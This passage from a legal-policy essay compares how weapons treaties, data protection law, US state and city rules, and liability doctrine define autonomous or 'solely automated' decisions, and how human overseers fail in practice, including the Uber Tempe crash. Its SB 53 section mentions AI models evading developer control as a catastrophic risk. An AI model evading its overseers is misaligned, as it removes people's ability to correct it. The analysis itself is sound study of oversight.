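The duties the group proposes don't contradict this definition. The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the GGE on LAWS, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also called for states to ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", the jammed munition can comply by self-destructing. If its link fails ten minutes after launch and a timer destroys it at 20 minutes, it can fly another 18 kilometres at 30 metres per second. That may be too far to keep nearby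 civilians safe, but an army can meet the duty. Under China's 2018 definition, the text would not have covered any weapon that someone could deactivate.

### Wide or narrow

Delegations argued over the definition on 31 August, the first day of the group's final session. France wanted a broad, technologically neutral definition because it only sets the subject, and the prohibitions come later (United Nations, 2026, morning transcript). Germany and Bulgaria also warned against narrowing it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft wording workable and asked states not to reduce its scope.

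China wanted to limit the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the afternoon's United Nations (2026) transcript. Its example was a device that lights up or marks targets and might, in extreme circumstances, hit and kill someone. The Chair answered that armies often find new uses for weapons, as with the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that turned out to be an excellent anti-tank weapon. China's approach has a precedent in the blinding-laser protocol, which covers lasers designed to blind, but that protocol applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Under China's wording, a maker could avoid the definition by giving the weapon another main purpose.

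The United States and South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethality, which is part of the group's mandate. Panama objected that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and asked whether an attack in which someone lost a limb would count. The adopted wording mentions loss of life, but a sub-paragraph keeps a system in scope even when a particular use kills nobody.

Czechia did not want the definition to automatically include missile defence systems, which protect cities or vehicles and have to work under strict time limits. This is the most reasonable of the requests for a narrower text, but the instrument's duties are a better place to address it. A rule can allow a defensive gun to fire without approval and still require its crew to limit where and when it operates. If the definition excluded the gun, neither part of the rule would apply. France correctly pointed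 out that the laws of war would still apply to any excluded weapon, but whatever the new instrument added would not.

The hardest argument was about the exclusion clause. Ireland feared a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and farther a weapon travels. The Chair proposed excluding a weapon only if personnel also determine the moment of engagement. Türkiye objected that this would bring under the definition fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions for which a person has chosen the target and the machine chooses only when to strike. Singapore added that nobody can fix in advance when a torpedo will hit a moving ship. Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and Brazil, which shared Ireland's concern, agreed. "Circumstances" is the better word, because changes around the target, such as a school bus parking beside a tank,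 affect the reliability of an old decision much more than the exact second of impact does.

Sari objects to a different part of the adopted text. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", and the group replaced this with "operating together". In a network, the sensor that finds a target may change from one attack to the next, so under the new wording a surveillance asset could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might send data to one. States might then have to review the asset's legality as a weapon. The Chair thought the two phrases meant the same thing.

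The wide definition survived better than some of the duties. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, on 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that armies cannot use lawfully. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", and "should" risked weakening existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. States that disliked a broad scope could accept it more easily when the text required less of them. Türkiye, for example, joined on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control.

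### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 states parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start treaty negotiations. They work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the draft mandate still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the last night of the meeting. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases had been removed by 3:30. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

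The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write its text on autonomous weapons, and states will then decide whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

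Paragraph 25 is the group's starting point, but it is only a "working characterization" that states may still change. The December 2025 draft expressly allowed for excluding certain types of system later, so Czechia can raise missile defence again, and China can raise the question of design purpose again.

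## Decisions made solely by machine

Data protection law uses the word "solely" where laws on cars, drones and weapons use "autonomous". Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain "human intervention", give their point of view and contest the result.

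The article therefore covers decisions that nobody takes part in, but gives people a right to have somebody take part. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated where it happens "without human intervention", and a few lines later lists human intervention among the safeguards.

The two provisions are consistent because they apply at different times. Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on whether a person takes part while the computer is making it. The right to human intervention applies afterwards, to people who ask for it. If a bank's computer refuses a loan on Monday and an employee reconsiders the refusal on Friday at the customer's request, Monday's decision was solely automated and the bank has complied.

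The definition is defective because human review determines both whether the law applies and what it requires. A company that has a person review a decision before making it may therefore not have to offer human review afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils written with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes these two functions of human review.

### A weak reviewer or none

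The objection to Article 22 can be set out as an argument:

1. Article 22 protects people only from decisions that are solely automated.
2. A decision is not solely automated if a person takes part in it, however slightly.
3. So a company can leave Article 22 by adding a reviewer who hardly ever changes anything.
4. So a person whose case passes such a reviewer has less protection than a person whose case nobody reviews.

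Suppose two lenders use the same software, and each refuses 200 applicants. The first has no reviewer and relies on the contract exception. Thirty of its applicants ask for human review, and a loan officer reads their files and reverses nine refusals. The second lender has a clerk who spends 20 seconds checking each refusal and reverses one. If the clerk counts as taking part in the decision, the second lender's applicants have no right to ask for a loan officer's review, so adding the clerk leaves eight more people without a loan.

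The clerk is a *nominal human*, a person placed in a process without real power to change its result. *Humanwashing* is named, by analogy with "greenwashing", after the practice of mentioning people to make a system look safer than it is. It warns that companies can promise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does. It adds that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, gave companies another reason to mention a human by excluding systems in which one played a role.

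Step 4 needs a qualification. The second lender's applicants lose the specific rights in Article 22, but they keep the GDPR's general protections, including the rules on fairness, accuracy and a lawful basis for using their data. LOTI adds that many decisions outside Article 22 are subject to human review and transparency duties under other rules.

### Meaningful involvement

Regulators reject step 2. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. LOTI also advises that review must be more than "a token gesture". On this view, the second lender's refusals are still solely automated, and the lender breaks the law by offering no way to reach a loan officer.

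The argument therefore fails when the human's role is purely nominal, but it still has force when the reviewer is merely hurried. Twenty seconds per file is clearly too little for a clerk and half an hour is probably enough for an officer, but the guidelines set no threshold in between. The number of reversals wouldn't show whether the review was adequate either, because a reviewer who agrees with every refusal may be careless, or the software may be right.

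Applicants also have trouble finding out whether the clerk really reviewed their application. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, at least those that Article 22 covers. An applicant who suspects that the clerk was a formality would want this information to prove it, but the lender can refuse to provide it on the ground that a person decided. *Humanwashing* goes too far in suggesting that the whole right of access depends on a decision being solely automated, because people can see their own data in any case. But it is right that they may learn very little about decisions in which a company claims human involvement.

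Baum and Laux identify a further problem by contrasting Article 22, under which it matters whether a person was present in the chain of decision, with the EU AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. A third lender's software might refuse applicants by default, while a trained officer can stop any refusal within 24 hours. The officer studies the doubtful cases and lets the other refusals stand. In Baum and Laux's terms the officer is a switch, so the refusals left untouched seem to be solely automated, although the officer's oversight may protect applicants better than a routine sign-off. Requiring meaningful involvement therefore gives the third lender no credit for its officer, though it does stop the second lender from benefiting from its clerk.

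The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat a powerless reviewer much as privacy regulators do. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adding a person who cannot in practice overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The paper predicts that only contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real until late 2027, when the AI Act's oversight duties start to apply. This overlooks the GDPR, which already lets privacy regulators ask what the reviewer does if a decision uses personal data.

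### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice gave its leading judgment on Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

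The Court held that the score was itself a decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Calculating the score was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applied. The Court added that the prohibition applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

The Court was worried about circumvention of Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank, which would have to explain the refusal, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. By treating the score as the decision, the Court in effect chose where the process ends, a choice that Baum and Laux's test leaves open. A bank employee who steps in after that point can't take the score out of Article 22, at least while the bank still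 draws strongly on it.

The judgment does not settle the case of the clerk, because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated and the Court had no reviewer to assess. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. The Court's reasoning about circumvention also refers to situations with three parties. The gap it describes would not arise when a bank scores its own customers, since the bank has the information they would ask for. However, the Court's view that "decision" is broad enough to include a credit score doesn't depend on who calculates it. It is therefore safer for the bank to assume that its own score counts too if it largely determines the outcome.

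*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly argues that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The reliance test can also classify a decision as solely automated when a person has reviewed it properly. If a score is accurate, conscientious loan officers will refuse nearly everyone who scores low, so their record will look like that of officers who never open the file. This is the less harmful mistake, because applicants gain rights they may not need.

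### The proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would allow solely automated decisions in listed circumstances instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

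The member states' negotiators took the opposite approach. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft circulated on 20 February 2026, went to a working group a week later. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the draft because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The existing article stays in force until the EU changes it.

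Neither version removes the word "solely", so neither directly addresses the problem of the weak reviewer. The Commission's proposal might reduce it indirectly, because a lender that can openly automate its refusals has less reason to hire a clerk to disguise them, and its applicants could still ask for a person. But lenders would still save money by avoiding those requests, and the proposal would not resolve EDRi's concern about losing the prohibition.

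### Two tests in one British Act

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This resembles the reliance test in SCHUFA, but under the Act it is only one factor.

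The Act writes the regulators' interpretation into law and lets ministers settle doubtful cases through regulations that state whether a given arrangement involves a person meaningfully. Such regulations could tell lenders whether a clerk's 20-second review is enough, which is now uncertain. A government could also declare a weak kind of review sufficient, though Parliament would have to approve.

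Most solely automated decisions no longer need a special exception in Britain. The main remaining restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data, or rely on a new legal basis the Act created. For other decisions, the company must inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because firms now face safeguards instead of a prohibition, they gain less by adding a nominal human to avoid the rules.

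For the intelligence services, the same section uses a much weaker test. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under this exclusion reading, if an official could reject any of 500 decisions but never opens one, none of the 500 is entirely automated.

The weak test also reduces the remedy. People affected by an entirely automated decision that the law authorises can ask the service to reconsider it or to take a new one that is not entirely automated. Under the amended definition, a new decision qualifies if an official merely had the opportunity to influence it. Nominal human involvement can therefore keep a person outside the regime, and can also satisfy the duty owed to people within it. If the right to reconsideration itself counted as an "opportunity" to reject the decision, no decision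 that carried the right could be entirely automated. The Act avoids this only if the decision-making process ends before the person requests reconsideration.

The police rules contain a different exception. A police force may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, if it reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Somebody with real influence over the decision must therefore look at it, even though the person affected might never know about it.

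### California's three requirements for a reviewer

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in important decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and health care. "Substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

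The clerk at the second lender fails the second requirement, and probably the first. This definition is the most useful one for a company that wants to know what to do, because it describes a reviewer whom the company can train and whose work it can document. But it sets no minimum time per case, and an outsider would still need the company's records to check whether a reviewer meets it.

An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score used as a key factor. The agency dropped that provision in 2025. The first lender could therefore fall outside the rules by having its loan officer properly review every refusal, which is a reasonable condition.

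Companies that remain covered must generally let people opt out of the technology. One exception is for companies that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in Article 22, a company falls under the rules because no human was involved in the decision and can comply by involving one afterward, but here the person must be competent at both stages. Companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

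### New York City counts the assisted decision

New York City began with a wider definition. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. The city's code, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, covers tools used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so the law applies to a tool that helps a recruiter even if the recruiter makes the decision. An independent auditor must test the tool each year for differences by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. None of these duties requires a person to watch the tool, so nothing in the law contradicts its definition.

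The problem arose in the rules that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote to implement the law. Under the final rules, a tool "substantially assists" only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) objected that the proposed definition was already narrower than the statute. That version included outputs used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the final rules dropped "or modify".

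An employer can therefore change whether the law applies by changing the weight it gives each criterion. If a tool's score counts for 40% of a hiring decision, a recruiter's assessment for 35% and a test for 25%, the law applies. If the weights are 34%, 36% and 30%, it doesn't, although the score matters nearly as much as before. The law would still apply if the employer used the score alone at an earlier stage. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), screening counts as an employment decision, but using a tool to search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply does not.

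| Law | What it covers | Clerk confirms every output unread | Officer weighs the whole file and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Covered, on the regulators' reading | Not covered, unless the score is itself the decision |
| Britain, general rule | Decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
| Britain, intelligence services | Decisions that no human has an opportunity to influence | Not covered, if the clerk could have objected | Not covered |
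| California privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Covered | Not covered |
| New York City | Hiring tools whose output is the only factor, the weightiest factor or overrules the others | Covered | Covered only if the output outweighs every other factor or overrules them |

### What silence means in New York

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested Local Law 144, which began to be enforced in July 2023. Between 24 October and 9 November that year, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They spent up to half an hour on each, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

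Of the employers sampled, 18 (5%) had published an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to candidates. Among the 267 then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The paper calls the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether an employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it. It lists seven possible reasons for finding nothing, which have different legal consequences.

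| Why the students found nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the tool is covered and is waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
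| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

The third reason depends on facts inside the company. Two employers can use identical software, yet the definition may cover only one of them because it gives the score more weight, and a rejected applicant can't see the weights. Some employers posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them under New York's rules, which also cover a tool that outweighs every other factor. One employer published an audit together with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

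The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of hourly workers. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices sent afterwards. Neither limitation affects the main point, because even a perfect search would not show how much weight an employer gives a score.

Nearly all the audits that employers did publish were favourable. An impact ratio compares the rate at which a tool selects one group with the rate for the group it selects most often, and US practice treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers publish selectively, though the published data can't prove it. They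 have a motive, because a low ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case, even though the city law sets no minimum. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year.

The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, later examined how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the December 2025 report. DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. Enforcement depends on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the department. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that DCWP had particular trouble identifying breaches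 when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These steps could show how much a score counts in a decision, which a website search can't. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to enforce the laws it administers more aggressively, with more money and staff under a commissioner who took office about ten months earlier. But an inspector still needs a reason to visit an employer that claims the law doesn't cover it, and *Null Compliance* found that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

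### SB 53 and the supervised catastrophe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines one category of harm partly by the absence of human oversight. The law applies to developers of frontier models, the AI models trained with the most computing power. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of one of three kinds. The first is expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The third is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

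An attack should still count as the third kind if a human is only nominally supervising it, because of the word "meaningful". If an attacker starts an AI agent, leaves a friend at the screen who doesn't understand what it is doing, and the agent shuts down a hospital network, the friend is not providing meaningful supervision. Without that word, the presence of any person could have taken the attack out of the category.

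Supervision by a competent human does affect how a case is classified. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to steal $2 billion over three days, and the group's leader studies the model's progress and approves each of four targets. Because the leader really supervises the model, the theft seems to fall outside the third kind. It also falls outside the other two, since it isn't a weapons case and the model followed its user's instructions throughout, yet the victims lose as much as they would have without supervision.

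One reason to treat supervised and unsupervised models differently is that criminal law already applies to a person who directs a crime, whereas a model acting alone leaves nobody obvious to charge. But SB 53 regulates developers, and the largest must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that followed the definition literally could leave out thefts and cyberattacks that it expected criminals to supervise well. The statute also doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a developer's own safety staff were watching the model and failed to stop it, the company could claim that the incident had meaningful oversight, though that claim would be hard to defend after a billion-dollar loss.

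## The duties and blame of the person left out

Definitions of autonomy leave people out, but oversight duties then require a person to supervise the machine. That person often has little to do until the machine fails, and is then the easiest one to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to absorb the force of a crash. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

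Elish's main cases are older than self-driving cars. In 1979 a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and operators made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks, yet early headlines blamed human error. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that aircraft model, but news reports focused on the pilots.

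The human operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and blame went to the software and its maker, not the technicians. Elish points out that the public heard of those accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already worked out the cause. Elish is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The argument is therefore a better guide to whom the public will blame in the first weeks than to who will lose in court.

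### The last six seconds in Tempe

Elish's article opens with the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph at night, and Elaine Herzberg was crossing with her bicycle where there was no crosswalk. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

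| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", then settled on "bicycle" | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
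| 1.2 | Calculated that a collision was imminent and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might have made the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

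While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which streamed the television show throughout. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no input from her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

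That estimate makes Vasquez an imperfect example of Elish's argument. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information, while Vasquez had a clear view of the road and working brakes. But Uber had made her failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the self-driving division had no safety department. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

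Arizona also required less of the company because she was in the car. Under an order the governor had issued 17 days before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to state in writing that the cars met federal safety standards and could reach a safe stop by themselves. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit a statement. The state had no process for checking these statements, so the exemption probably made little difference, but the state was accepting a person in the seat in place of evidence about the car.

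Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023). Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and the company settled with Herzberg's family, Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. Vasquez was partly to blame, so her conviction didn't simply put the blame on the wrong person. The case fits Elish's argument more narrowly, because prosecutors charged only the person nearest the crash, although investigators had found failures at levels well above hers.

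### Whether blame keeps people attentive

One objection to protecting operators is that someone who can't be held liable has less reason to pay attention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, argues more generally that immunity relieves people and companies of the responsibility to act with care. The objection has some force in Vasquez's case. Her phone began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so the boredom of a long watch can't fully explain the streaming.

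Uber's operators already faced the threat of punishment before the crash. The company could dismiss them for using a phone at the wheel, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The threat was weak because Uber usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation. After the crash, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert the operator and notify a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Only the company could make these changes, and legal pressure on operators alone would have given it little reason to do so.

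Elish accepts that society has to hold humans accountable because it can't hold machines accountable in the same way, and doesn't ask for operators to escape all responsibility. The objection is a good argument against abolishing the operator's liability, but not against making the company liable too. It also assumes that an operator who tries hard enough can do the job, which is doubtful.

### Whether overseers catch errors

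*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, makes the classic case for doubting that operators can take over when automation fails. It argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Operators must then step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but they have been losing practice while the machine did the work. They also lack an up-to-date understanding of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one up.

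Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She would have automatic alarms detect rare faults, but somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. She calls the monitor's task "impossible" when a company installs a computer because its judgement is better than a person's and then asks a person to judge its decisions.

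In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable while shifting accountability to front-line staff. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

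The older experiments support Green's first point, though some overseers trust a system too much while others stop using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations at first, then drifted back to their earlier habits.

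*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how an AI agent's record of its actions affects the people checking it. With a standard display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries between them, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then tried three other designs and found that attention to the steps gave useful context but could also encourage overreliance. Their final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is awkward for a law that relies on a reviewer's approval, because a better display could make approvals quicker and more confident without catching more mistakes.

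*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. In one of its two studies, participants received long answers from a version of GPT-4 and could check them online, and half also received structured research guidance from the same model. The paper concludes that it is hard to give people meaningful help in judging such a system's answers.

None of this shows how often a remote supervisor or a ship's master ashore would catch errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Laboratory participants usually know they are there to find mistakes, so real supervisors with other work to do may well perform worse.

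*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) examines what makes error detection possible, which is more useful than asking whether humans are good overseers. Detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. In Tempe, a person could have seen Herzberg and the brakes would have stopped the car, so the failure was in the overseer's attention. Someone overseeing a large remote fleet may not have time to look.

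### One supervisor and twenty vehicles

Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 vehicles. Each vehicle sends one alert an hour, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. Handling the alerts takes the whole hour, which leaves no time to watch a vehicle that has not sent one.

The supervisor could only just keep up if the alerts arrived exactly three minutes apart. Real alerts would bunch together, and the supervisor could not work ahead during quiet spells, so the backlog would tend to grow. The table assumes that alerts arrive at random and that the supervisor handles them one at a time. If *u* is the share of the hour spent on alerts, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 3*u* / (2(1 − *u*)) minutes before the supervisor starts on an alert.

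| Vehicles | Minutes of alerts per hour | Average wait | Time left to watch each vehicle, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 30 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 45 | 4.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 19 | 57 | 28.5 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 60 | Keeps growing | None |

A supervisor's duty to intervene depends on how it is worded. If it means watching each vehicle and correcting its mistakes, a supervisor of 20 vehicles constantly breaches it, as does a supervisor of five, who can watch each one for only nine minutes an hour. If it means answering alerts, it is realistic for five or ten vehicles, provided that they can wait safely. It isn't realistic for vehicles that need a human to take over within ten seconds, because even with ten vehicles, half the alerts would arrive while the supervisor was busy. If the duty means only having working controls, the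 supervisor of 20 meets it but is close to being a nominal human.

Answering alerts also covers only the failures that a vehicle detects. Uber's software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have sent an alert for most of the time in which a person could have prevented the crash. A supervisor who spends the whole hour answering alerts would miss every failure of this kind.

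The duty therefore makes more sense if it falls mainly on the company, which chooses how many vehicles each person supervises and whether a vehicle can stop safely without an answer. The supervisor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an urgent alert or handling one carelessly, but not for failing to notice a vehicle they had no time to watch. A supervisor whose employer expects 20 alerts an hour also has a reason to approve whatever the vehicle suggests. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on the same pressure among people who review automated decisions, who "are on a tight schedule". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system should not harm a person's career when they work under a throughput target.

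A fixed limit on vehicles per person would be crude because, unlike a limit on waiting time, it would not adjust to improvements in software. If better software halved the number of alerts, the supervisor of 20 vehicles would have 30 minutes of work an hour and an average wait of a minute and a half. But halving the alerts would also halve the supervisor's practice, and Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

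### California bars the autonomy defence

Companies can also try to blame the machine. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out a similar argument by barring defendants who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.law).

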